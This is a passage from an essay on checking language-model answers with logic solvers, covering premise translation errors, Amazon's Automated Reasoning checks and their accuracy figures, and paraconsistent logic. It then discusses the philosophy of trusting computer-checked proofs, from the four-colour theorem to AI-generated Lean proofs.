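Let S(x) mean "x strongly inhibits CYP3A4" and R(x) mean "x raises blood levels of simvastatin". The clarithromycin answer becomes:

- ∀x (S(x) → R(x))
- S(clarithromycin)
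- Therefore R(clarithromycin)

A solver can test this argument by assuming that the conclusion is false and looking for a contradiction:

1. It adds ¬R(clarithromycin) to the two premises.
2. It applies the general rule to this drug, which gives S(clarithromycin) → R(clarithromycin).
3. From this and the second premise, it derives R(clarithromycin).
4. This contradicts the formula added in step 1, so the conclusion cannot be false if the premises are true.

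With azithromycin the solver goes through the same four steps and certifies that R(azithromycin) follows, because it takes the false premise S(azithromycin) as given.

If the model had supplied the correct premise, ¬S(azithromycin), the solver would report that neither R(azithromycin) nor its negation follows, because the general rule covers only strong inhibitors. A model putting that result into words might still write "azithromycin does not raise simvastatin levels", which fits the pharmacology but isn't what the solver found.

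### Where errors enter

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, documentation from Amazon's cloud-computing business, gives a short workplace rule. Full-time employees who have worked for more than 12 months are eligible for parental leave:

(isFullTime ∧ tenureMonths > 12) → eligible

Suppose that a later page of the handbook excludes people on fixed-term contracts. If the translator misses that page, the solver will certify that a full-time, fixed-term employee with 18 months' service is eligible. If the translator adds the exclusion as a separate rule, fixedTerm → ¬eligible, the same employee is both eligible and ineligible, which is a contradiction. The translator has to put the exception inside the first rule:

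(isFullTime ∧ tenureMonths > 12 ∧ ¬fixedTerm) → eligible

When a text states a general rule and a specific exception, human readers let the exception override the rule without noticing. In standard logic, adding a premise never removes a conclusion, so an exception cannot override a rule. Some formal languages for legal texts, such as Catala, have exceptions built in.

Vague terms cause a different problem. The handbook may not define "full-time" for someone who works 32 hours a week, or settle whether six months of unpaid leave count as service. The translator has to choose, and the solver then treats the choice as part of the rule. Some rules have no natural cut-off. *interwhen* (2026), which describes software that checks a model's reasoning while it runs, gives "respond as soon as possible" as an example of a rule that is hard to check.

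The choice of variables also limits what the solver can consider. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a pupil who uses a fake doctor's note to claim he can hand in homework late. The check may approve the claim if the formal policy has no variable for whether a note is fake. Even if the formulas are perfect, the solver will certify a wrong answer for an employee with 8 months' service who tells the chatbot she has 18.

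Translating formal language back into words can fail too. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) studies the formal policies that determine which requests a cloud system allows. It found that models explained these policies fluently but not precisely enough to rely on. The paper's tool measures how well a simplified description matches the requests that the policy allows, and rejects the description if the match is too poor. In a user study, the tool raised people's accuracy on the hardest part of reviewing a policy change from 39% to 93%.

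### From one translation to many checks

Three systems from 2023, Logic-LM, LINC and SatLM, established the pipeline, according to *CPUNeSy* (2026). LINC samples several translations from one model, runs a theorem prover on each and takes a majority vote on the results. *CPUNeSy* calls single-attempt translation brittle and lists later systems that check and repair the formulas, or keep the whole chain of reasoning in symbols so that errors show up midway.

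According to *Prove What You Can* (2026), a system that translates the whole problem at once depends on getting the whole translation right, while one that reasons step by step can reach the wrong verdict because of a single missing or unsound step. The paper's method has a model propose derivations, uses a solver to validate each one, and attempts repairs only where the result is uncertain. In *VERICOT*, Feng, Weir and colleagues (2026) translate each step of a reasoning trace into logic and identify the premises it needs, which at least gives a reader a list of claims to look up.

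Another precaution is to check the translation with a round trip. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett have a model translate rules from two Texas statutory codes into logic, back into English, and into logic again. A formal tool then tests whether the two logical versions of each rule are equivalent. As with repeated answers from one model, agreement is weaker evidence that the translation is right than disagreement is that something went wrong. If the first translation drops the exception for fixed-term contracts, the English version will probably lack it too, and the second logical version will match the first.

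### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

The best-documented commercial system is Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks, which tests chatbot answers against a company's written policy. An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, explain how it works:

1. A model translates the policy document into variables and rules, which a person can then correct.
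2. When the chatbot answers a question, three models separately translate the question and answer into premises and a conclusion.
3. A solver checks whether the translations agree in meaning. By default, all three must agree.
4. The solver tests the conclusion against the policy and the premises. It returns "Valid" if the conclusion follows, "Invalid" if it contradicts them, "Satisfiable" if they leave it open, and "Impossible" if the premises themselves contradict the policy.

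In the paper's example, a pensioner with $35.40 wants to visit a park in the low season, when admission costs $37.50. A chatbot answers that she cannot afford it, but she can if she pays partly with credits. Without credits, a 40% discount, a $10 processing fee and 10% tax bring her cost to $35.75. Credits cost 60 cents for each dollar of admission, and using them reduces her discount to 25%, so her total before tax becomes $38.125. If she pays $15 of that with credits that cost her $9 and the rest in cash, she spends $32.125, or about $35.34 with tax. The solver found this possibility and returned "Satisfiable", whereas two Claude models judged the chatbot's answer valid.

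That is an advantage of using a solver, but the result depends on the translation of one phrase. The park's policy applies the tax to "the final expense", which the worked example translates as what the visitor spends. If the park meant to tax the admission fee of $38.125, her total with credits would be $35.94, and the chatbot would have been right.

### What "99%" measured

In August 2025, AWS advertised its Automated Reasoning checks in *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025). AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) promised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". Neither page describes the test behind the figure. Both also promise "provable assurance", but AWS's documentation limits the mathematical guarantee to the solver's step and warns that the translation into logic may contain errors.

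An and colleagues, most of whom work at Amazon, later published a test that covers translation as well as inference. They report more than 99% "soundness", which they define unusually as the share of all tested answers that the system did not wrongly approve. Answers it did not approve count toward this share, so a checker that approved nothing would score 100%. The researchers acknowledge that the measure rewards abstention, and they also report other measures.

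They tested 563 question-and-answer pairs about written policies three times each, using formal policies that nobody had corrected by hand.

| | Right answers | Answers that were wrong, incomplete or had no basis in the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Approved as "Valid" | 169 | 10 |
| Not approved | 962 | 548 |

The system wrongly approved 10 answers in 1,689 decisions, which gives a soundness of 99.4%. But it approved only 14.9% of the right answers, and its accuracy, the share of all decisions that were correct, was 42.4%.

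In this test, 94.4% of the answers approved as "Valid" were right, compared with 67% of all answers. Approval was therefore good evidence that an answer was right, with a likelihood ratio of about 8. For a chatbot that was right 90% of the time, the same ratio would raise the probability that an approved answer was right to almost 99%. Failure to approve was very weak evidence of error, because 64% of the unapproved answers were right. These figures may not carry over to real chatbots, because the researchers made most of the faulty answers by mechanically altering right ones, for example by deleting a condition.

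The solver's contribution also looks smaller when compared with a method that doesn't use one. When three language models judged the answers directly and all had to agree, 92.4% of approved answers were right, and they approved more than twice as many right answers as the solver-based method. They also approved 30 faulty answers, compared with 10 for the solver-based method, a difference that matters to a company answering thousands of customers a day.

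Logic-LM could not translate 1,149 of the 1,689 items at all, and LINC could not translate 696, compared with 5 for Amazon's system. Amazon ran this comparison itself, on the kind of task its product was built for.

Requiring three translations to agree cut faulty approvals from 27 to 10, but it also nearly halved the share of correct answers approved, from 28.0% to 14.9%. Agreement also cannot reveal errors in the formal policy, because all three translations use the same one. If that policy lacks an exception, three perfect translations of the customer's question will lead to the same wrong verdict.

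### Correcting the policy by hand

An and colleagues also studied Ryanair's refund policy, which begins with a general statement that passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated get no refund, and lists exceptions later. The automatic translation turned the general statement and the exception for passengers denied boarding into separate rules, like the clumsy version of the leave rule. When a test question involved such a passenger, the system returned "Impossible" and identified the two conflicting rules, which showed the person revising the policy what to fix.

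Some problems needed a decision from someone who knew what the airline intended. For example, passengers may get a refund under the policy if departure is delayed by at least five hours, but it is unclear whether this includes passengers who waited and took the flight.

After several hours of human work, the system approved 20 of 44 right answers, up from 11, and none of 18 faulty answers, down from 2. The improvement is plausible, but 18 faulty answers are too few to show that the system had stopped approving them. A system that approved 15% of faulty answers would still approve none of 18 about one time in twenty. The revision process also excluded only about a third of the test items.

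Amazon also suggests giving the solver's findings to the chatbot so that it can revise rejected answers. On policies from six businesses, the share of answers approved rose from 9% to 46% after three rounds. However, the same system provided the feedback and judged the revisions, so it may have approved some of them because it mistranslated their new wording. A separate test is somewhat reassuring, because after up to ten rounds Amazon's system approved an answer to only 1 of 14 questions that the source documents could not answer, while the three language-model judges approved answers to 9.

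Work on contracts also suggests that clear rules matter more than the format of a model's reasoning. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a system that reviews contracts against company policies. Its single-run accuracy was 76.1% when the model worked from the original policy and 84.4% when it also had a more explicit version of the rule. Prompts that structured the model's reasoning made no meaningful difference.

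### A logic that can tolerate contradictions

Amazon's system takes its premises from a document. If a language model supplies them instead, one reply may contradict another, and in standard logic every statement follows from a contradiction. *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (Allen, Chhikara and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction does not imply every statement.

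Their model does not have to reason in logic. The software consults it about atomic sentences, which apply a single predicate to named things, such as Sedative(valium), and the logic does the rest:

1. The software asks the model several times whether it can verify the sentence, and takes the majority answer.
2. It asks several times whether the model can refute the sentence, and again takes the majority answer.
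3. It combines the two results into a pair and stores the pair, so that the sentence keeps the same value throughout.

| Can the model verify it? | Can the model refute it? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Evidence for the sentence only |
| No | Yes | Evidence against it only |
| Yes | Yes | A "glut", or conflicting evidence |
| No | No | A "gap", or no evidence either way |

A third value covers replies that don't follow the instructions, but none occurred in the main tests.

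The logic calculates the values of longer sentences from these pairs. "Not A" swaps the two entries for A. "A and B" counts as verified if both parts do, and as refuted if at least one part does. Suppose the model both verifies and refutes A, "azithromycin strongly inhibits CYP3A4". Then "not A" and "A and not A" also have the pair (yes, yes). In this logic, an argument is valid if its conclusion counts as verified whenever all its premises do. "Valium is an antibiotic" can have the pair (no, yes) while "A and not A" counts as verified, so "A and not A" does not imply "Valium is an antibiotic".

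Allen and colleagues prove that the logic's proof system remains sound and complete when a language model supplies the values. Soundness means that whatever the system derives from some premises follows from them, and completeness means that it can derive everything that follows. The proof is short because the logic already allowed atomic sentences to have any pair of values. A model's stored answers are therefore one of the interpretations the logic covers, and any other interpretation can also be written as a table of stored answers.

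The theorems would hold even if someone filled in the table at random. Allen and colleagues state that their results do not concern the quality of the values. If the model verifies the false premise about azithromycin and fails to refute it, the system will derive the false conclusion without violating either theorem. The theorems also assume that the words given to the model express the right sentence.

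### How good the model's values were

Allen and colleagues measured that quality on 800 question-and-answer pairs, half with right answers and half with wrong ones. The pairs came from GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, and SimpleQA, a set of short factual ones. They compared their method with asking the model once whether each answer was true. They scored both by macro F1, which averages performance on the right and wrong answers. Perfect judgment scores 1, and random guessing scores about 0.5.

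| Test and type of model | Score when asked once | Score with separate verification and refutation | Share of pairs with a definite verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, large | 0.63 | 0.70 | 59% |
| GPQA, small | 0.56 | 0.61 | 50% |
| SimpleQA, large | 0.66 | 0.74 | 58% |
| SimpleQA, small | 0.57 | 0.62 | 50% |

The new method scored higher in every row, but it was scored only on the pairs for which it gave a definite verdict, while the simpler method had to judge every pair. Some of the gain probably came from skipping hard questions. Allen and colleagues regard abstaining as a strength, and in medicine it may well be, but the simpler method might also have improved if it could abstain.

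A score of about 0.7 means that roughly three in ten definite verdicts were wrong. If a conclusion needs two premises that are each 70% likely, Adams and Levine's theorem guarantees only that its probability is at least 0.4. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are old by now, and newer ones would probably do better.

Gluts, in which a model both verifies and refutes an answer, made up about 30% of all results, but they did not always reflect a real conflict in the evidence. On SimpleQA with one style of prompt, the glut rate was 59% for GPT models and 20% for Claude models. The questions were the same, so much of the difference must come from how the models tend to respond.

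A second test used 28 general rules about medicines and 200 facts about particular drugs. The researchers had deliberately made some of the rules false, including one that benzodiazepines (sedatives such as Valium) are not addictive. The software derived 712 further statements and queried GPT-4o about each. It found 92 gluts, in which a derived statement conflicted with GPT-4o's answer, including 25 claims that particular opioids are not addictive. The rest of the collection remained usable despite the contradictions.

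This shows that the method can identify a bad rule from its consequences. But any textbook would expose the planted errors, and Allen and colleagues leave a full analysis of errors to later work. If the collection contained S(azithromycin), the method would flag it only if GPT-4o had learned that it is false.

The wording of the formulas matters here, unlike in an ordinary solver, which treats names as arbitrary labels. Allen and colleagues warn that a model may fail to assess a technical predicate such as `Cyp3a4Inhibitor` even when it has the relevant knowledge, because the abbreviated name may not elicit it. They recommend plain names and suggest retrieving documents for specialised claims.

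### What would justify the premises

A model translating mathematics can usually take agreed axioms and definitions as given. But An and colleagues point out that a policy checker has to formalise the background as well as the question. Premises outside mathematics also need different kinds of support.

| Premise | What could support it | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time staff qualify for leave after 12 months | The company's current handbook | The exception is on another page, or the handbook is out of date |
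| This employee has worked here for 18 months | Payroll records | Someone entered the wrong start date |
| Azithromycin does not inhibit CYP3A4 | Laboratory measurements, or guidance based on them | The conditions measured differ from the patient's |
| Thirty-two hours a week counts as full-time | A ruling by the person responsible for the policy | The ruling conflicts with the law or with earlier decisions |

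Company policies are closest to mathematics. A company makes it true that staff qualify for leave after 12 months by adopting that rule, much as a mathematician makes a definition true by stipulating it. A citation to the handbook can therefore come close to settling that premise. Amazon's software links each formal rule to the sentences it came from, so someone who knows the policy but not the logic can compare them. But the handbook provides no evidence of the employee's start date, which is an ordinary fact.

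Adopting a rule cannot make azithromycin inhibit an enzyme. A measurement is better support for a claim about the drug's effects, but it may need another premise to connect it to the question. Pfizer's finding that azithromycin left atorvastatin levels unchanged bears on simvastatin only if the two statins respond to azithromycin in the same way. A pharmacist would know whether they do. If she approves the premises, the patient also has someone responsible for them, which the model could not provide. But she needs to approve what the formulas mean, including any exceptions they omit, as well as the English sentences they came from.

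Databases can support many premises at once, but their gaps are easy to misread. A program that treated every drug missing from the FDA's table of examples as a non-inhibitor would be right about azithromycin but wrong about any strong inhibitor the FDA had not listed.

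## Believing a proof that nobody understands

A claim about azithromycin depends on somebody's measurements, whereas a theorem is supposed to need only a proof. The contrast is less clear when nobody can read the proof. Nautilus' *From Solving to “Digesting”* (2026) puts the argument for the Riemann hypothesis at roughly 250,000 pages, so someone reading thirty pages a day would need almost 23 years to finish it. Almost everyone who believes the theorem will do so because proof checkers accepted the code. Philosophers have disagreed about what kind of reason this is since the 1970s, when they debated the computer-assisted proof of the four colour theorem.

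### The four-colour theorem

In 1852 Francis Guthrie was colouring a map of the counties of England and noticed that four colours were enough to make every county differ from its neighbours. The question of whether four colours are enough for every map stayed open for about 125 years, as Thomas, in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem*, recounts. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that they are. Secco and Pereira (2017), in *Proofs Versus Experiments*, outline the proof, which goes roughly like this:

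1. Suppose that some map needs five colours, and take the smallest one that does.
2. Any such map must contain at least one arrangement of regions from a certain list.
3. Each arrangement on the list is "reducible", meaning that if a map containing it needs five colours, so does some smaller map.
4. The map in step 1 was therefore not the smallest, which is a contradiction.

Alfred Kempe had published a proof of this kind in 1879 with only four cases, and nobody found the mistake for eleven years. Appel and Haken's list had 1,834 arrangements, and their computer took over a month to check them. Appel recalled that people over forty at an early talk could not believe that a computer proof was correct, while younger people had the same doubt about 700 pages of hand calculation.

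In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that the proof had changed what mathematical knowledge is. Philosophers call knowledge a priori if its justification does not depend on experience, and a posteriori, or empirical, if it does. His argument, as Secco and Pereira reconstruct it, has four steps:

1. A traditional proof convinces mathematicians, they can survey it, and they could in principle write it out in a formal language.
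2. The proof of the four-colour theorem is convincing and formalisable, but nobody can survey it, because the computer's calculations would take more than a lifetime to check by hand.
3. Mathematicians therefore have to trust the computer, and their grounds for trusting it are empirical, as they are for a laboratory instrument.
4. So the theorem is known a posteriori, and the concept of proof has to change to make room for experiments and their errors.

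Secco and Pereira object that Tymoczko uses "survey" loosely, and they borrow a distinction from O. Bradley Bassler to make the term precise. A proof is locally surveyable if a person can check every step, and globally surveyable if a person can grasp why the steps are enough to prove the theorem. Appel and Haken's proof is only globally surveyable, since anyone can follow the four-step outline above without checking 1,834 arrangements. The Riemann proof is even less surveyable, because its human co-author could not confidently explain how the later parts work.

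Paul Teller replied that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of a proof. If a good mathematician writes a proof that is too hard for Teller to follow, it is still a proof in the ordinary sense, and so is a computer's. This seems right about the word "proof", but it doesn't answer the third step, because even if the computer produced an ordinary proof, people still had to find out that it had.

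Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker accepted the third step but denied that it was new. Someone who multiplies two large numbers on paper also relies on her pencil, her eyesight and not having made a mistake, so calculation has always had an empirical side. Swart (1980) instead argued that it is reasonable to regard all mathematical truths as a priori, however people arrive at them, and proposed a new category between conjecture and theorem.

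Dag Prawitz agreed with Tymoczko that the theorem is known only a posteriori, but he did not think this made it less certain. A computer's report of a proof can be more trustworthy than a person's. His distinction between the source of a justification and its strength is the most useful one for a reader deciding what to believe, because "empirical" describes only the source.

The practical worry was that the program might contain a mistake. In the 1980s a student, Ulrich Schmidt, found an error in the proof. Appel and Haken replied that it did not affect the result, and published a routine for correcting errors of that type. Appel had argued that readers who doubted the calculations could write their own program to repeat them. Researchers have since formalised the whole theorem in a proof assistant.

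### Burge's comparison with memory

Tyler Burge rejected Tymoczko's third step in 1998. Duede and Davey defend his view and extend it to AI in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*. Burge starts from memory. A mathematician halfway through a long proof needs a lemma, a smaller result that she remembers proving the day before. She uses it without testing her memory, and her paper will not contain the premise "my memory is reliable". She relies on the reasoning she remembers, so her belief in the lemma is as a priori as it was when she proved it.

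Malmgren's *Is There A Priori Knowledge by Testimony?* says that, for Burge, memory in such cases keeps the justification available but adds nothing to it. He calls the mathematician's right to rely on memory an entitlement. *Cognition through Understanding*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, explains that Burge reserves "justification" for cases in which a person can cite her reasons, while an entitlement makes a belief reasonable even if she can't. The entitlement is defeasible, so the mathematician loses it if she learns that she has been misremembering things all week.

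Burge thinks Appel and Haken could rely on their computer in the same way, because it did what they would have done by hand, only faster. At any moment they could in principle have said which arrangement the computer was working on and what it was doing with that arrangement. Duede and Davey call such a process mathematically transparent. They contrast it with Burge's example of a genius who is always right but whose explanations nobody can follow. Her record gives people good inductive grounds for believing her, but no a priori entitlement. Duede and Davey deny that these grounds amount to mathematical knowledge.

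Duede and Davey compare a language model to the genius. Suppose someone trained a neural network to recognise maps that can be filled in with four colours, and it never made a mistake in testing. Its answer for a new map would be well supported, but nobody could say what reasoning produced it. A proof checker changes this because it works transparently. At inference 15,435, for example, a person could say that the checker is confirming that the step follows from two earlier lines. Duede and Davey conclude that, with such a checker, people can have a priori knowledge of a theorem whose proof came from an opaque model, even if no human could check the proof.

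One objection is that the justification is empirical after all, because engineers had to test the computer before anyone could sensibly rely on it. Duede and Davey reply that the tests only establish that the machine can do the reasoning, and that belief in the theorem then rests on the reasoning itself. Their reply is plausible. A mathematician recovering from concussion may need a neurologist's assurance before she relies on her memory again, but her belief in the next theorem she proves will still rest on her proof.

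A bigger weakness in the comparison with memory is that memory can preserve a justification only if somebody already had it, and nobody had checked the 1,834 arrangements before the computer did. Burge therefore needs the stronger claim that the computer reasons on the mathematicians' behalf, the way someone might reason with pencil and paper. Tymoczko would say that this claim assumes what he denies, because he sees the computer as an instrument that mathematicians consult.

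Transparency also depends on what a person knows. One of Lean's developers can explain what the kernel is doing at a given step, but to someone who has never seen Lean code, the kernel is as opaque as the genius. And everyone who knows about the kernel bug of July 2026 has a reason for doubt. To remove it, they have to learn that their version contains the fix or that other checkers agree, and both are empirical facts. Burge could say that removing a doubt is different from supplying a ground for belief. Still, most people who believe the Riemann hypothesis because of Lean probably have the kind of justification Tymoczko described, while a few specialists may have Burge's kind. Prawitz's argument implies that this need not make the majority's belief any less secure.

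### The certificate and the sceptic

Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician at the Université du Québec à Montréal, believes claims verified in Lean but calls this "basically an appeal to authority" in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), published five weeks after OpenAI released its 722 papers. He does not consider himself to know the results until he has studied them and convinced himself, and he finds a Lean certificate an unsatisfying substitute for a person's own doubt.

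Friedman takes his standard from Descartes, who resolved to accept nothing until he was entirely convinced. Descartes admitted that this is too strict for most of life, because the senses can deceive us. Friedman thinks mathematicians can meet it because their objects are abstract. He also thinks doubting benefits them, and borrows an example from the mathematician David Bessis, who claims that a straight line can cross a circle at no more than two points. A reader who tries to picture a line crossing at three points will fail, which convinces her that the claim is true. The attempt also gives her a better mental picture of lines and circles than being told the claim is true would have.

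Friedman combines this with an account of proof by the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes. In *The Dialogical Roots of Deduction*, she argues that deductive reasoning has the structure of a dialogue between a prover, who wants to establish a claim, and a sceptic, who resists until the argument compels her to agree. The prover closes gaps in the argument by answering the sceptic's objections. Suppose the prover claims that the sum of two even numbers is always even. The sceptic asks why, and the prover answers that the numbers can be written as 2a and 2b, so their sum is 2(a + b). The sceptic might then ask whether a + b has to be a whole number, and the prover would have to explain why it does.

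The sceptic can believe the claim. Friedman's teachers challenged him on well-known results, which they surely accepted, so that he would learn to answer such challenges. An author working alone plays both parts by anticipating a doubtful reader's questions.

Friedman describes formal verification as a mechanised version of the sceptic's role in a dialogue with a prover. The proof checker's kernel requires a rule for every step, without the fatigue or embarrassment that might stop a person from objecting. But it doesn't address whether "even" means what people think it means, why the prover chose this route, or whether the theorem was worth proving. Someone who reads the certificate learns that the proof passed, but has not been persuaded by the argument itself.

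### Theorems taken on trust

Friedman's standard would leave mathematicians knowing very little mathematics. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that Mathlib contains nearly 300,000 theorems and that anyone who needs one can cite it without proving it again. Mathematicians have done the same with journals since long before Lean, citing results from fields they have never studied and trusting that the author and the referees were careful.

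That trust was sometimes less justified than it seemed. In *Can AI truly prove anything?*, Nesterov (2026) recalls David Hilbert's definition of a proof as a list of formal statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. As far as he knows, no mathematician has tried to publish an article whose proofs strictly met this definition. In practice, a proof counts as correct when other mathematicians accept it. Some famous papers have been wrong, according to the mathematician Andrew Granville in Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'*.

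Thomas Hales proved the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, with hundreds of pages of argument and extensive computer calculations. After years of work, the referees at a leading journal could not certify the whole proof (The Indian Express, *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*). Hales turned to formal verification, which took about 20 years of human labour. For that theorem, the formal check was better evidence than the referees' opinion.

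AI makes the older kind of trust harder to maintain. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, told Live Science that terrible mathematicians used to write terribly too, emphasising the wrong things, but that "AI has broken that signal". If readers can no longer use good writing to decide which proofs deserve their attention, a certificate becomes more valuable.

"Authority" is also a poor word for a public check. Someone who doubts a famous mathematician's claim that a proof is correct can only ask another expert or spend years learning the subject. *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman Who “Debunked” The Claude-Alpöge Riemann Proof* (Singal, 2026) reports that outsiders compiled the Riemann code themselves, and that at least one of them streamed the progress bar during the hours it took. They did not have to take Alpöge's or Anthropic's word for whether the code compiled.

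Readers who don't run the code themselves still rely on testimony, but that testimony is unusually well supported, because if an author's code failed to compile, someone would probably report it the same day. Critics also have specific claims to challenge. Singal describes one who declared the Riemann proof flawed on the day it appeared and kept saying so after the Lean and Mathlib communities had endorsed it. To refute the certificate, she would need to show either that the formal statement is wrong or that several checkers have accepted a bad step. Singal reports that experts think everything has held up.

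Friedman can fairly answer that when a mathematician used to cite a theorem she had never checked, she could usually assume that its author understood the proof and could answer questions about it. For the newest results, there may be no such person. But that doesn't make the theorems less likely to be true, so his complaint is stronger as a point about understanding than about authority.

### Knowing that it holds and knowing why

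NPR's interviews about OpenAI's 166-page Navier-Stokes manuscript show that mathematicians can believe a proof without understanding it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said that the Lean code had compiled and that mathematicians therefore seemed to agree that the proof was correct. (Lean had actually checked a somewhat different proof of the theorem.) But he also said that the paper "is not written for humans" and, as it stood, "doesn't teach us much". It doesn't indicate which parts are important, which are routine or how an idea in one place is used in another. James Maynard of Oxford found it very difficult to get any human understanding from the proof, and said that understanding had been the point of the problem.

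The complaint was about one badly written paper as well as about AI. Gómez-Serrano thought the proof could advance the field after "some serious re-writing". Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who had used AI heavily while working towards the same result, admitted that his own rushed paper was not very well written either.

Even before language models, people could know a theorem without understanding it. Two decades after Appel and Haken's proof, Thomas wrote that the four-colour theorem was "not yet fully understood". Swart argued that any proof that works by checking every case has the same character, whether there are five cases or 1,834. This suggests that the lack of understanding was not due to the use of a computer.

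*Epistemic Value of Proof* argues that formal correctness is neither the goal of an ordinary written proof nor what makes it valuable. On this view, a formal error matters because it is a sign that the reasoning differs somewhere from successful mathematical reasoning. This explains why mathematicians can learn a great deal from a paper with a small, repairable error and almost nothing from a flawless file of code. It explains less convincingly why they believe theorems, since a proof that taught its readers a lot but turned out to have an irreparable gap would not justify its conclusion.

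In October 2026, thirty-two mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard to discuss how the profession should respond. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that formal proof "supplement existing mathematical practice" and that experts in each subject guide the construction of reusable libraries. If a paper's authors have not clearly divided their roles, the report says they should collectively understand the paper in detail and take responsibility for its claims. It adds that neither formal nor AI-based checking replaces this responsibility.

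These professional rules concern what authors owe to readers, and they don't imply that a reader is wrong to believe a certified theorem. The report also recommends that departments give less weight to being first to prove a result, particularly if an AI tool can find the argument with little work. It describes turning a verified AI proof into readable mathematics as an important contribution to knowledge. A certificate could even encourage people to do this work, because they can spend months on an obscure proof without worrying that the theorem might be false.

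### What a reader loses without understanding

The argument about even numbers shows what an explanation can add. If a checker certified that the sum of two even numbers is even, a reader would have an excellent reason to believe it. If she also saw that 2a + 2b = 2(a + b), she could tell that the argument works with any whole number in place of 2, so the sum of two multiples of 7 is a multiple of 7. She could also explain the result to a child and see why the argument fails for odd numbers, which have no factor common to all of them.

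Mathematicians value difficult proofs for similar reasons. Buckmaster hoped that understanding the Navier-Stokes equations more deeply would provide new tools for studying complicated flows, and eventually better models of turbulence and of the lift on an aircraft wing. Learning only that some solution blows up provides none of these. Nautilus gives an example from medicine, where MRI scans became much faster after researchers realised they could use similarities between scans to reconstruct an image from far fewer of them. Those researchers had to understand the existing mathematics well enough to see what else they could use it for.

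A formal proof does allow some exploration without understanding. Someone can delete one of the theorem's assumptions, rerun the checker and see whether the proof still works. If it does, she has a more general theorem. If it fails, she learns only that this proof used the assumption, not whether the theorem needs it. Friedman describes telling a famous mathematician about a problem, who identified the necessary assumptions within one conversation, while Friedman and his supervisor had needed several months to find them.

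Understanding also helps people notice when they have answered the wrong question. OpenAI's Navier-Stokes proof passed Lean's checks with a contrived force in it, but experts objected to the force because they knew why people had asked the question. *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI* (Brune and van Erven, 2026), a draft plan for Dutch mathematics, lists the problems with and without a force as separate achievements.

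Finally, someone who understands a proof can deal better with defeaters. Suppose researchers discover another bug in Lean's kernel. A mathematician who has followed the argument for a theorem still has that argument, and may be able to see that the bug does not affect it. A reader who has only the certificate must suspend judgement until somebody runs the code through a corrected checker. She is also unlikely to discover a problem herself. If a consequence of the theorem clashed with something she believed about prime numbers, she would not know where in the 17 million lines to start looking.

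Understanding a proof does not guarantee that it is correct. Readers could follow the four cases in Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem, but they missed the mistake for eleven years. A proof checker would have rejected a formal version the first time anyone tried to compile it.
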